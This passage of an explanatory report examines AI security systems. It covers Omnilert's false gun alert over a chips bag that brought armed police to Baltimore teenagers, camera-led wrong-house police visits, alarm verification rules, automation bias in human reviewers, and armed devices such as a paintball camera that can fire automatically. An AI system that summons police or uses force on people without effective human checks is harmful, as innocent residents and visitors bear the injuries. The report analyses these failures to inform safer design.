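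Allen remembers about eight police cars arriving. In WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, he says the officers got out with their guns pointed at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him. The lawsuit alleges that at least six cars came and that officers handcuffed and searched all four boys. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, which draws on body-camera footage, says officers detained all four but searched only one, and found the Doritos bag.

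As the officers left, one of them allegedly said, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem," according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. If he did say it, he was admitting that the boys' safety had depended partly on how they reacted when armed police suddenly arrived, and running would have been understandable for a 16-year-old.

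Nobody fired, but the harm was considerable. A month later Allen was in therapy and avoiding the benches where he had been sitting, his grandfather told The Banner. A designer's estimate of the harm from a needless police call should include incidents like this, even though they would not appear in any count of injuries.

### How a cancelled alert reached the police

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the incident and published its report in November 2025. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The office wrote that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The Banner reported that the principal told investigators she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

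The district told investigators that it had trained principals in person before turning the system on, but had no attendance logs to prove it. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips* says the report found that this principal had received no Omnilert training. It also says she told the resource officer in a message that the object "might not" be a weapon.

That doubt was gone by the time officers were on their way to a person "with a weapon", which probably affected how they arrived. The county police said the officers acted appropriately and proportionally on the information they had. Izzy Patoka, a county councilman quoted by ArcaMax (2025), similarly said that an officer who hears there is a weapon has to be careful. The students' lawyers reply that the officers had more information. In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, Kelleher quotes one lawyer as saying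 that every officer had a photo of a boy holding a bag of chips. No court has ruled on that claim.

The police department had also received the cancellation. Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked there, and the lawsuit says all 15 were automatically notified that it had been cancelled. The department sent armed officers in response to an alert that one of its sergeants had helped cancel 15 minutes earlier. The inspector general warned that once the police are involved, the school district loses control of what happens to an alert.

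The software's alert did no harm until a person revived it, as a defender of automation could point out, but only because the system waited for the safety staff to decide. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, had argued for less waiting when the district bought the product. In Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023), he said that the automated response determines "whether lives are lost or saved". Omnilert lists notifying the police among the responses its product can start by itself.

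If the software had requested officers at 7:04, they might have reached the boys at about 7:10, since the first officer on the real evening arrived six minutes after the principal's report. The safety staff would still have cancelled the alert by 7:06, leaving about four minutes to tell the officers on their way. On the real evening, the call went ahead even though the staff had cancelled the alert 11 minutes earlier.

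### What the software saw, and whether it was biased

People still disagree about what set off the alert. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified object near his hip, and not to the bag itself. When the police showed Allen the picture, he said it looked like a bag of chips.

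The inspector general's explanation is the more worrying one for a home. If the position of a hand can matter more than what it holds, a phone, a torch or keys could cause the same mistake, and people carry all of these to a front door.

The report also found no racial bias in the software. Allen and his three friends are Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. According to The Banner, the inspector general reasoned that the software looks at a moving object and doesn't consider race or gender. This is weak evidence on its own, because software can make more mistakes about one group without receiving race as an input. Face recognition does this, and a gun detector might too if, for example, it is worse at separating the edge of a dark hand from a dark object. A better test would compare false alerts per student across racial groups, and with thousands of alerts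 the district may have enough data to try it.

The finding covers only the software. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white, which testing the detector could not show.

### Under 1 percent, or over 99 percent

Baltimore County's system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required alerting the police, according to the inspector general. If every alert had gone straight to the police, nearly all of their visits would have been unnecessary.

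The students' lawsuit cites the same report to claim that more than 99 percent of alerts were false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. The New Republic presents this as the inspector general's own finding, but the inspector general counted alerts that needed the police, which isn't quite the same as counting false positives. WYPR (2024) reported that the cameras had picked up things like water guns. A detector that looks for gun shapes has arguably worked correctly when it flags a water gun, even though nobody needs to call the police.

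A child with a water gun is still not a threat, so the lawsuit's figure may be close to the truth. But a school could deal with a real weapon without calling the police, and some alerts that went to the police may have been wrong. So neither figure gives the system's precision.

The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day. That figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, but it gives a rough sense of scale. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so each would produce a false alert about once every 790 days. Someone with one such camera at home might go more than two years without a false alert and reasonably conclude that it was reliable. But if one in ten American households had one, the cameras would together produce about 17,000 false alerts a day. Home cameras that look for suspicious behaviour as well as guns would probably produce more.

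The benefits are less well documented. When a school board member asked in 2024 what the cameras had found, the superintendent said the system was mainly a deterrent and that she didn't know of a way to count the people it had deterred. After the Kenwood incident, a councilman said officials had shown him examples of the system helping prevent bad outcomes, but the public statement doesn't describe any. In November 2026 Omnilert apologised to the four students, and the district said it was still using the software in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

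### A clarinet and a pickup truck

Kenwood is not the only school with a reported false alert. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists another from Omnilert at Parkville High School, in the same district, after which staff moved students to another place. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* mentions a December 2025 incident in which a Florida middle school went into lockdown because ZeroEyes, a rival system, mistook a pupil's clarinet for a gun. A lockdown affects every child in the building, many more than the four boys affected by the false alert at Kenwood.

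Police can also go to the wrong house when the camera has read the scene correctly. At about 3 a.m. on 26 September 2026, police in Lexington, Kentucky, took a report of an armed assault during a road-rage incident. The victim described a dark Ram 2500 pickup but didn't know its plate number. Officers searched for a matching truck on the city's network of Flock cameras, the brand Oakland also uses, and got one result. It led them to the house that Will Penn shares with his 94-year-old grandmother.

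Penn and his fiancée had been home from a taco truck for 27 minutes when their doorbell camera recorded the first police car. Penn counted at least ten officers around the house, and the video shows one with his gun out before he knocks, according to WKMS's *Flock search that led Lexington police to surround wrong home intensifies debate* (2026). The officers soon told the couple they weren't suspects and left about ten minutes later.

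The police say this "was not a misidentification", because they were following up a vehicle that matched the description. They are right in the narrow sense that the camera had photographed a real truck, but they put too much weight on the match. The department explained that there was only one result because of the time of day, which makes the result sound stronger than it was. The network can only return trucks that pass a camera. If two similar trucks were on the road that night, and each was equally likely to pass one, a single result was as likely to be the wrong truck as the right one.

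Officers did try to confirm the match by showing the picture to the victim, who was very confident it was the same vehicle, according to LEX 18's *Lexington couple questions Flock cameras after lead mismatches their car*. But the search had already selected a truck that fitted the victim's description, so the victim might have recognised any dark Ram 2500. Penn says his truck has a weather station, an antenna and a light bar on the roof because he chases storms. If nobody had mentioned those to the police, asking the victim about them would have been a much better test than asking whether the truck looked familiar.

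A home system could make the same mistake with a person. If a camera reports a man in a dark jacket and the police find a man in a dark jacket nearby, the match is some evidence that he is the man on camera, but it isn't evidence that the man on camera was a burglar.

An alert that gives only a location can be even less help to police in telling who is a suspect. The Independent's *Lawsuit* describes a 2022 case against the city of Chicago over ShotSpotter, a network of microphones meant to detect gunfire. One of the plaintiffs, Daniel Ortiz, alleged that police responding to an alert arrested and jailed him arbitrarily. A home camera's police call also gives officers an address, and they have to work out who belongs there.

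### Calls that someone makes on purpose

Some false calls are deliberate. In December 2022, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles announced charges against two men over a week of hoax emergency calls in November 2020. Prosecutors alleged that the men took over the Ring accounts of about a dozen households around the country, made false reports that sent police to those homes, and streamed the camera footage online while the officers were there. The men allegedly sometimes taunted the officers through the cameras' speakers.

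The hoaxers in that case needed a person to phone the police and tell a convincing story, and a dispatcher had a chance to ask questions. If a camera could request the police by itself, someone who took over the account might not need a convincing story, because the report would come from a product that the police had agreed to trust, with a correct address and perhaps real video of the resident walking around in the dark.

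A police department that responds only to alarms backed by video would normally be better protected against false calls, but it could be more vulnerable to this kind. Stronger account security would help, but it wouldn't stop someone from acting out a threat in front of a neighbour's camera, which would send the police to the neighbour's door.

Such a hoax can get someone killed. In December 2017, a man in Los Angeles falsely reported a shooting and hostage-taking at a house in Wichita, Kansas. Police surrounded the house, and an officer shot and killed Andrew Finch, a 28-year-old who had nothing to do with the call, when he came to his front door.

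### How often these calls end in injury

No one appears to have published a rate of injuries or deaths at false burglar alarm calls. Calculating one would require knowing how many false alarms police attended and at how many of those visits somebody was hurt or killed. Police departments often count the false alarms, but a shooting may be recorded separately, without the reason officers went to the address.

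A false alert can lead to a police shooting. In June 2019 a sheriff's deputy in Greenville County, South Carolina, went to a house only because of an accidental medical alarm. The homeowner, Dick Tench, came to the door with a gun, and the deputy shot and wounded him. Tench didn't know who was outside at that hour, so he had reason to be armed, and it was reasonable for the deputy to be frightened of an armed man.

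Even a very low rate of serious injury would matter if cameras called the police automatically on a large scale. The porch cameras in the earlier example would make about 98 million false calls a year if one in ten American households had one. If one call in a million led to a serious injury, there would be about 98 such injuries a year, and if one in 100,000 did, there would be about 980. The police would never attend that many calls, so these figures are an upper limit for each rate.

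The injury rate for ordinary alarms, if anyone measured it, would probably underestimate the rate for cameras, because cameras send officers to a person rather than an empty building.

### When the person the police find lives there

The software error at Kenwood could easily happen on a porch, where people also hold small objects in poor light. Doubt about the alert could also be lost before officers arrive, as it was at Kenwood, because a camera's report may first pass through an agent and a dispatcher. The mistake that revived the Kenwood alert is less relevant to a house, which has no principal to forward an old message. A house also has no safety department that can cancel a bad alert in two minutes.

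The largest difference is who the officers meet. At the school they found the boy in the picture, but at a house the person who caused the alert may be gone. Suppose the camera mistakes a courier's scanner for a gun at 9 p.m. and calls the police. The courier leaves after 40 seconds, and officers arrive seven or eight minutes later, about the average for an urgent call in West Los Angeles. By then he is several streets away. The resident hears noises outside and opens the door, perhaps holding a phone or a kitchen knife, to officers looking for someone with a gun.

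A resident mistaken for a burglar may not know that the police are coming if the system called them without asking her, whereas a real burglar would expect them. A resident who is deaf, frightened or confused might not follow shouted instructions, and a teenager the camera failed to recognise could have trouble proving that he lives there.

Once the police arrive, the camera could make things worse. Penn's doorbell recorded armed officers approaching his house at 4 a.m., and at Antioch the gun detector raised an alert on the police. A home system that did the same might sound its siren at the officers, making it harder for them and the resident to hear each other when they most need to. Its maker could prevent that by silencing the camera once the police are on their way. It could also message the resident that they are coming, although she may well be asleep at 4 a.m.

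## Does a human check solve the problem?

A false alert can bring armed officers to a resident's door, so the obvious safeguard is to have a person check it first. Alarm companies have used people to do this for decades, with mixed results. In 2000, Salt Lake City police responded to 9,439 alarms and found that 64 were valid, according to the Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response*. Monitoring companies typically phoned the property before calling the police, so most of those false alarms had already passed a human check.

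### From the door sensor to the patrol car

Suppose a neighbour comes to water the plants in an empty house and can't remember the alarm code. Opening the door trips the sensor, but many control panels wait briefly before they send a signal outside the house. If she enters the code in time, the panel doesn't send one.

She doesn't, so the signal goes to a monitoring centre. An agent there sees the address, which sensor tripped and a list of people to phone. The agent calls the house and then other numbers on the list, a procedure called enhanced call verification. If the house has cameras, the agent may also watch a clip of the neighbour with her watering can.

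If someone on the list says all is well, the agent closes the event. Otherwise, the agent contacts the local emergency communications centre, which also answers 911 calls. A call-taker enters the details into the dispatch software, a dispatcher sets a priority, and officers go when they are free. If the householder then calls back to explain, the agent should try to cancel the visit.

Without video, the agent learns very little. Blackstone and colleagues write that the monitoring centre usually calls the police if nobody answers the phone or if the person who answers doesn't know the code. A neighbour who set off the alarm may not want to answer a phone in someone else's house, and a burglar probably wouldn't answer it either, so an unanswered call is weak evidence of a burglary, but the centre calls the police anyway. These agents may have stopped many other false alarms that never appeared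 in police figures, but almost all the alarms they passed on were still false.

### When the police ask for more evidence

In December 2000, Salt Lake City stopped accepting a phone call as sufficient verification of a burglar alarm. Its verified response ordinance required someone to go to the property and find signs of a break-in before the police would respond. Usually a private guard did this, for about $35 a visit. Police still responded to panic and robbery alarms, which people set off themselves.

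Alarm responses fell to 898 in 2001 and 635 in 2007. The department says the change freed 8,482 officer hours in its first year. Officers also seem to have reached urgent calls sooner, although accounts differ on by how much. The department puts the improvement at nearly a minute, while the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Excellence in Problem-Oriented Policing* (2001) reports a drop from five minutes to three. Blackstone and colleagues found that the average response time for top-priority calls fell from about 12 minutes in 2000 to five and a half in 2002.

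The effect on burglary is much less certain. The city recorded 2,169 burglaries in 2000 and 2,512 in 2002, a rise of 16 percent, and the annual total didn't fall below the 2000 level for good until 2011. Blackstone and colleagues estimated the 26 percent reduction by comparing the city with a weighted average of similar cities, for which their model predicted about 560 more burglaries a year. They had only nine cities to choose from and don't claim that the policy caused the difference. Other versions of their analysis gave reductions of between 7 and 23 percent. The figures give little reason to fear that burglars would take advantage of the policy, but they don't establish that it prevented burglaries.

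Salt Lake City's results apply to homes, since the ordinance covered them, but they come mainly from guards who went to the property. A guard can try the doors and talk to a neighbour who has come to water the plants, which a remote agent looking at a dark video clip can't do. The results therefore don't show that video review works equally well.

Seattle adopted its own version on 1 October 2024. Its police respond if audio, video, a panic alarm or an eyewitness indicates that someone is illegally entering a property or trying to. In 2023, the city received about 13,000 burglar alarm calls, and fewer than 4 percent led to an arrest or a crime report, according to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*.

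Burglaries in Seattle fell by 18 percent in 2025, according to the Seattle Police Department's *2025 SPD Year in Review* (2026), so there was no visible surge after the policy. But the drop isn't evidence that the policy worked, because overall crime in the city fell by the same percentage and burglary fell by about 16 percent nationally.

The alarm industry opposes these policies. Keefer (2024), in *Some Cities Are Requiring Alarm Verification for Response*, reports that Seattle was only the 19th of 18,000 American police agencies to adopt one in 24 years. He also lists eleven agencies that tried verified response and dropped it after complaints and concerns about crime. Keefer works for the Security Industry Alarm Coalition, which promotes a model ordinance that about 1,000 agencies have adopted.

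The industry's alternatives include fines, registration and more phone calls to householders. An alarm company employee claimed in SecurityInfoWatch's *Verified Response Law Isn't Working* (2006) that these had cut false alarms by up to 70 percent in some cities. If 99 in 100 alarms were false before, a 70 percent cut would still leave about 30 false alarms for every real one.

Stan Martin, whose industry coalition sued the city of Sandy Springs over its alarm rules, raised an objection that is harder to dismiss. He told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that householders might check their own alarms and meet a burglar. People who can't afford a guard or a camera are the most likely to do so. Verified response therefore gives households a reason to buy cameras and more influence to the person or AI interpreting the video.

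### Five levels of evidence

The Monitoring Association, a trade body for monitoring companies, has developed a national standard, ANSI/TMA-AVS-01, for grading the evidence behind a burglar alarm, with help from police and emergency centres. The association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* lists nine certified monitoring operations, including those of ADT and SimpliSafe. The table follows a 2024 draft of the current version, the association's *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard*.

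| Level | Meaning | Evidence that earns it | Calls to the householder first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No need for the police | A valid cancellation, a contact who confirms all is well, or video showing no threat | The agent doesn't contact the police |
| 1 | An alarm with no other information | A tripped sensor | Yes |
| 2 | Someone is probably there, with unknown intent | Video or audio of an unidentified person | Yes |
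| 3 | A threat to property | Broken glass, a forced door or a likely crime | Usually, but local rules and customer instructions may allow an immediate police call |
| 4 | A threat to life | A weapon used threateningly, a fight or threatening language | No |

Every alarm starts at level 1 and moves up or down as the agent learns more. The agent then begins the call to the emergency centre by giving the level, for example "Residential Intrusion Alarm Level 2 with confirmed human presence". The police can use the level to decide whether and how urgently to respond. In Seattle, a level 1 alarm wouldn't meet the city's rule and a level 3 alarm probably would. Level 2 is doubtful, because a person on the property isn't necessarily entering it illegally.

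The levels are clearly better than calling every alarm a burglary, but they classify the evidence without giving a measured probability that the alarm is real. A department could set priorities much better if it knew what share of level 3 alarms in its area had been real.

An alarm can also reach these levels without a person seeing the video. Under the draft, video analysis that indicates a person is present can support level 2, and software can also confirm a threat to property or life. At level 4, the agent contacts the emergency centre without calling the householder first, because a real attack leaves no time for that call. Suppose a camera mistakes a courier's scanner for a gun, and the monitoring company accepts that as a threat to life. The agent then won't call the householder, who might have explained that she was expecting a parcel. A camera's reports of weapons therefore need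 to be unusually reliable.

### How people review a machine's answer

An agent who watches the video could catch that mistake, but people tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Researchers call this automation bias, and the EU's AI Act mentions it in its rules on human oversight.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced group classified about 80 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

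In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested a task closer to threat review, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, while those with none were slightly inclined to distrust the AI. A short course about the software might therefore make a new agent trust it more without making her better at spotting its mistakes.

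Neither experiment tested monitoring agents. A clip of a neighbour carrying a watering can is much easier to read than a mammogram, so agents may do better. They may also do worse, since they have less training than radiologists and often have to decide in seconds, as the Omnilert reviewer did at Kenwood High School.

In the empty-house example, calling the police required evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 260. For the agent's approval to be strong enough evidence, if she approves 95 percent of real burglaries, she can approve only about one false alert in 270. If she approved one false alert in 20, her approval would raise the chance of a real burglary to about 27 percent, far below the 83 percent threshold.

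Calling the householder can help, because she may know that the neighbour has a key. A monitoring company could avoid much of the delay of phoning by messaging her the clip while the agent is still watching it.

### Rare burglars and busy agents

Agents also miss real threats, partly because they see so few of them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did.

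That is close to the rate of real burglaries among alarms. In the timing example, a fast agent got police to 73 percent of burglaries before the burglar left. If she also missed 30 percent of burglaries, the figure would fall to 51 percent, so her mistakes would do far more harm than the 30 seconds she took. A man climbing through a window is easier to notice than a tool in a crowded bag, but a clip of a burglar who walks in could be hard to judge.

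Because real threats are rare, human reviewers tend to dismiss alerts, while automation bias leads them to trust the software. Someone who has seen 50 false alerts in a row will probably dismiss the next one, unless the software labels the object a gun. The design of her screen could easily determine whether she misses a real threat or acts on a false alarm.

The volume of alerts makes both problems worse. Alert 360, which monitors homes and businesses, processes more than 500,000 video alarms a month from over 7,000 cameras, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Alert 360 Opens New Monitoring Center in Tulsa*. That averages about 700 an hour, but the rate is higher at busy times, such as a windy night when branches set off cameras all over a city.

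Delays grow quickly as agents get busier. Suppose alerts arrive at random for one agent, and each takes her a minute on average. By a standard queueing formula, if she is busy half the time, a new alert waits an average of about a minute before she opens it. If she is busy 80 percent of the time, the average wait is about four minutes. Waits would be shorter for a team that shares one queue, but a company that promises a response within 30 seconds still has to keep agents idle for part of the night or hurry them.

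Companies increasingly use software to reduce the number of clips that people must review. Noonlight's filter discards clips in which it finds no person, and the company claims 99 percent recall and 97 percent precision, according to Security Today's *Noonlight Updates Video Monitoring Solution* (2026). If those figures hold at night, the filter discards one in 100 clips that contain a person before an agent sees them. The precision figure means that 97 percent of forwarded clips contain a person, but it doesn't measure how many of those people are burglars.

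Solink, which makes a similar system for businesses, uses a vision-language model to filter and rank alerts. Solink (2026) says that "a person always makes the final call", but this applies only to alerts that reach the queue. The time saved by filtering is still worthwhile if agents spend it looking more carefully at the remaining clips, but it doesn't improve accuracy if the company uses it to give each agent more cameras.

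### Approval, veto and later review

A person can approve a response before it happens, stop it during a countdown, or review it afterwards. The main difference between the first two is that if nobody does anything, a response that needs approval doesn't happen, while one with a countdown goes ahead.

Suppose a camera raises 100 false alerts, and the agent is too busy to look at 20 of them within 30 seconds. None of those 20 reaches the police if a call needs her approval, but all of them do if she only has a veto, where the call goes out unless she stops it. A veto works better for real burglaries, because the police still get the call when she is busy. Under the definition used here, a response that goes ahead because nobody stopped it is still autonomous.

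The control panel that waits for a code is a veto of this kind, and it works fairly well because the person who set off the alarm can often cancel it. The man with the misdelivered parcel can't cancel a camera's countdown because he has no code, and the householder who could stop the call is asleep. A countdown may be acceptable before a siren, since a mistake does limited harm, but before a police call it would often amount to no human check.

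Although a review afterwards can't undo an order to kneel at gunpoint, it can stop repeated mistakes, such as the fire alerts that Kristi Buckley's camera kept raising about brake lights. To stop them, the reviewer needs to know what the software reported and which version was running. The AVS-01 draft requires monitoring centres to keep alarm records for at least 12 months, with enough information to reconstruct any automated analysis of the video.

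Cancelling a police call after the system has made it falls between a veto and a later review. If officers take seven minutes to arrive, a householder who explains the mistake within two minutes can still prevent the visit, provided the message reaches the officers.

### When software answers the alarm

Emergency centres are now automating their end of the call too. RapidSOS's *Alarm Call Automation* describes an AI system that answers calls from monitoring agents on the centre's ten-digit line, asks the questions the centre has chosen, and sends the answers to dispatch staff. Staff can read a live transcript and listen to the audio, and the system can transfer a call to them if there's a problem.

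The 911 centre in Cary, North Carolina, handles about 31.5 alarm calls a day, so it tested the system. Its manager, Doug Workman, says in RapidSOS's *How the Town of Cary’s 911 Center Uses AI* that his staff used to ask inconsistent questions and sometimes recorded wrong information. He says they now handle calls faster and more consistently, but the interview gives no error rate and comes from RapidSOS, which sells the system.

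RapidSOS's *Non-Emergency Automation Is Evolving* (2026) goes further and describes software that can handle some types of call, such as alarm activations, "from start to finish". The centre decides which calls to automate and when a person takes over. In a 2025 test, Fairfax County, Virginia, limited its AI to calls that didn't need police, firefighters or medics (Fairfax County, 2025). That was more cautious, because an alarm call is a request to send the police.

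Other dispatch centres are removing the phone call. Cleveland Police Dispatch and Chagrin Valley Dispatch (2026) announced that alarm information will go electronically into dispatchers' systems. This prevents misheard addresses, but call-takers lose the chance to ask, "Did you actually see a gun?"

As long as an agent still watches the clip, automation at the emergency centre mostly replaces typing. The risk is much greater if software also raises the alarm. Verkada (2026) sells organisations a system that gives spoken warnings to someone who loiters and then raises an alarm, which the customer can set to dispatch the police. Its announcement lists a live agent as another option after the warnings, not as a required step before police are dispatched. A visitor who is deaf or doesn't speak English might not respond to any of the warnings, without meaning harm.

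If such an alarm went straight to an automated emergency centre, the first person to consider it might be a dispatcher reading a few lines of text, and a police officer might be the first to see the visitor. An AI call-taker could ask follow-up questions, but if the caller is also software, the caller's answers would come from the same camera that may have made the mistake. None of the companies here describes a complete home system like this, although the parts now exist.

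### Making the check harder to bypass

A cancellation should apply to everyone who received the alert. At Kenwood, the cancellation was a separate text message, which the principal missed. A better system would replace the picture behind the original link with the word "cancelled" and disable forwarding. The emergency centre's software would also reject any later request based on the same alert. The Baltimore Banner reported that the school district planned annual retraining instead. Training may help, but a principal could still open a link that shows the picture after the alert has been cancelled.

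The alert should also go to as few people as possible. Baltimore County sent alerts to staff in school buildings "for awareness", although the safety team decided whether to call the police. If each recipient has a 1 percent chance of wrongly acting on a cancelled alert, the chance that at least one of 15 recipients will do so is 14 percent. A home system could first alert one agent and one householder, and tell other family members only after the agent or householder confirms the alert.

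If the police do go, they should get video from a few seconds before and after the alert, not just the frame that triggered it, because an object that looks like a gun in one frame may clearly be a phone a moment later. The clip can also help officers tell the resident from the visitor. But if the image is poor, officers who expect a weapon may still make the same mistake as the software.

The wording sent with the clip also matters, because "Person with a weapon" can leave out how little anyone may know. A more useful message would be "Software reported a possible gun. One agent watched the clip and could not identify the object. A resident may be at home." The AVS-01 draft has a field for weapons and burglar tools but none for how certain the agent is or whether that agent watched the video. The emergency centre's software would also need to copy the full message unchanged into its own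 form.

Finally, the monitoring company has to find out whether its agents catch mistakes. The draft requires an audit at least every 90 days, normally of 10 percent of alarms, up to 200. The company must take corrective action if fewer than 80 percent of the level decisions were accurate, judged on the information available at the time. If 2 percent of alarms are real, a random sample of 200 would contain about four burglaries. An agent who misses 30 percent of burglaries would have about a one in four chance of getting all four right.

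Planted alerts give a much better measure. Airports already insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and a monitoring company could mix recorded burglaries into its real alerts. In a test with 50 recorded burglaries, the agent who misses 30 percent would miss about 15. To measure automation bias, the company could add 50 clips of harmless visitors, each with a false report from the software that the visitor has a gun. The system would need to block any police call that a test alert produces.

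The tests could improve agents' work as well as measure it. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep noticing targets afterwards, when they were rare. An agent could do a practice session like this at the start of each night shift.

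## What changes when the device itself can use force?

An armed camera can't take back a paintball or tear gas once it fires, whereas a monitoring agent who wrongly sends the police has a few minutes to call them back. The camera also acts without an officer, who would at least look at the visitor before using force, so a software mistake can injure someone within seconds.

### The camera with a paintball gun

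In April 2024, OZ-IT, a small Slovenian company, announced PaintCam Eve, a security camera that fires paintballs. Its creator, Srečko Dumanić, writes in *PaintCam Paintball-firing Security Cam* that he had the idea after an intruder got into his house while he was 6,000 kilometres away and his wife and 10-year-old were at home. The police caught the man, but Dumanić wanted something that could protect his family when he couldn't.

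*Paintball Shooting Security Camera Targets and Fires Pellets at Intruders* (Shandil, 2025) describes a camera for which the householder sets up a warning zone and an action zone. When an unfamiliar person approaches the warning zone, the camera speaks and starts a countdown. Its message ends, "You have five seconds to leave the property!" (TNW, *Intruders beware*, 2024). If the person stays, the camera can fire paintballs or tear gas pellets.

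The householder must approve each shot in manual mode, but Eve can fire without approval in automatic mode. The company's promotional video seems to show both modes, according to Popular Science's *Startup pitches a paintball-armed, AI-powered home security camera*. In one scene, Eve counts down and shoots a stranger in the chest by itself. In another, a father watching on his phone decides not to shoot his daughter's boyfriend. Eve leaves that decision to him because the boyfriend is standing next to someone it recognises. The neighbour with the misdelivered parcel comes alone, so Eve would start the countdown if it were in automatic mode.

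Face recognition is supposed to stop Eve from shooting the family, but Popular Science reported that apparently only the most expensive of the three models would have it. The sales page, Prelaunch's *Eve*, also advertises a laser targeting system that can mark an intruder from 98 feet (30 metres) and spare innocent passers-by. Accurate aim protects bystanders, but it also makes a hit more likely when the software has picked the wrong person.

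There is no good evidence that Eve ever reached a buyer. Its Kickstarter campaign closed on 7 June 2024 with 57 backers and $79,666. Men's Gear had counted 68 backers with 32 days to go, so more people apparently withdrew in the last month than joined. Three more people backed the camera on Indiegogo, another crowdfunding site. The listing there, Dumanić's *PaintCam Paintball & AI Detection Security Camera*, gave an estimated shipping date of December 2024. OZ-IT showed the camera at CES in January 2025, when Shandil expected it to ship early that year. In November 2025 the listing still described it as a prototype, although the company may not have updated the label.

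Eve illustrates what an automatic weapon for the home would do, but no buyer appears to have published a review, so it has no track record.

The idea isn't unique to OZ-IT. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) concerns Axon, a much larger company with a similar ambition, and hobbyists can already build a crude version at home. Hackaday's *Security Camera Gets Several Defensive Upgrades* (2026) describes a garage camera that uses a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to track objects and can control a foam-dart gun autonomously. A foam-dart gun is hardly a serious weapon, but the tracking software doesn't depend on what the gun fires.

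### Drones with a person at the controls

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers, announced on 2 June 2022 that it was developing drones armed with the electric shock weapons. Less than ten days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that the drones could incapacitate a shooter within seconds, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). He also said that humans should make every decision to use force.

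Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned four days later. A few weeks earlier, the board had voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow trial, in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. The new plan went much further by placing drones in schools and public places in advance and using AI surveillance to activate them. The members objected mainly to the constant surveillance, to Axon's failure to consult them, and to a weapon that they thought had "no realistic chance" of solving mass shootings. Most of these objections applied even though a person would decide when to fire, so the resignations were not a judgment on automatic firing. Axon halted the project the day the members resigned, as Balsamo (2022) reported in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*.

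Another company, the Texas start-up Mithril Defense, has now put a similar idea into a school. Its system, Campus Guardian Angel, keeps small drones in boxes inside the building. When a staff member presses a panic button, pilots in Austin use live video and maps to fly the drones to the attacker. The drones can flash lights, sound sirens and spray pepper gel, and as a last resort they can ram a person at up to 60 mph.

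Deltona High School in Florida began using the drone system in autumn 2026, according to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?*. Three more Florida schools and five in Georgia were preparing to adopt it, but officials said in October that it wasn't yet working in at least five participating schools. Florida's Broward County school district said it had not authorised any specific capability, including pepper spray. Nobody has used the drones in a real shooting.

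Accounts differ on what can launch the drones. The company's chief executive, Justin Marston, says in KERA News' *3 states are testing out drones as a way to stop school shootings* (2026) that they launch only when staff report an imminent threat to life. DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026) reported that an AI camera detecting a weapon could also launch them. The difference matters less than it would for Eve, because a pilot flies the drone in both accounts. But a pilot who receives an AI gun alert already expects to find a gunman, as the officers did at Kenwood High School.

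Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*, 2026) that he worries a pilot might hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the shooter. Marston says the company will ask local police for permission to use force but won't wait for it in an emergency, so the final check would be a private employee looking at a screen, perhaps a thousand miles away.

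Having a person at the controls also takes time. The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds of an alert. The shooting at Antioch High School lasted 17 seconds, so someone would have had to press the button within two seconds of the first shot for a drone to arrive before it ended. The drones would be much more useful in a longer attack like Uvalde if the doors were open, since they can't get through closed ones. Michael Dorn, another consultant, points out in Blad's *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026) that several teachers often press their buttons at once, which makes it hard to tell where the attacker is.

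A school shooting is about the strongest case for remote force, because people are dying and a witness has reported it. When a home camera raises an alert at 11 p.m., there is usually no killing in progress and no witness. The main obstacle to putting human pilots in charge of home devices is the number of alerts, rather than the price. Blad reports that leasing the drones and crew costs about 50 cents per square foot a year, which would be about $1,000 for a 2,000-square-foot house, slightly less than Ring's monitored service. But the crew had five pilots, who can cover many schools only because alerts there are extremely rare, and alerts from thousands of homes would keep them busy all night.

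### Fog instead of a projectile

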